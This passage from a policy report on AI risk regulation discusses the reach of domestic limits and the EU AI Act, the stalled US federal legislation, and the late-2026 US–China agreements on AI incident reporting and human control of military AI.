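Developers in other countries are a more serious problem, but their existence alone doesn't make a domestic limit useless. Suppose domestic companies run a total risk of 0.8% and foreign companies 0.2%. If the minister halves the domestic risk, the total falls from 1% to 0.6%. Foreign developers would have to triple their risk to cancel the gain, which they might do if they won over customers and researchers.

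A government with a large market can also bind companies based elsewhere. The EU AI Act applies to foreign providers that sell models in the EU, so they must comply or give up those customers. The Act gives the EU little influence over a foreign army or a developer with no European business. Limiting their AI development would require an agreement with their governments.

In the United States, the federal government would be better placed than any state to negotiate such an agreement, but it still had no comprehensive AI law in early December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, thinks states should keep authority over issues such as fraud and leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. He considers three years a lifetime in AI and objects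 to a proposal to block state rules for that long.

New legislation is possible, since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act to add audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. But Trump remains president, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

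### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in terminology. The American announcement uses the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese one uses "AI".

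Before the two presidents met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges could eventually make risk estimates more comparable, and the governments could use the incident channel to warn each other about a fault that affects systems in both countries.

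Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, Bessent said afterwards, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this agreement. The agreement covers only one use of AI, and neither government has explained how the other could check compliance.

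On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He had previously argued that regulation would help China overtake the United States. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would require, when the countries would negotiate them, or how they would apply. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. The two governments have announced no limit on total risk, compute or the pace of development, and no inspections of each other's developers.
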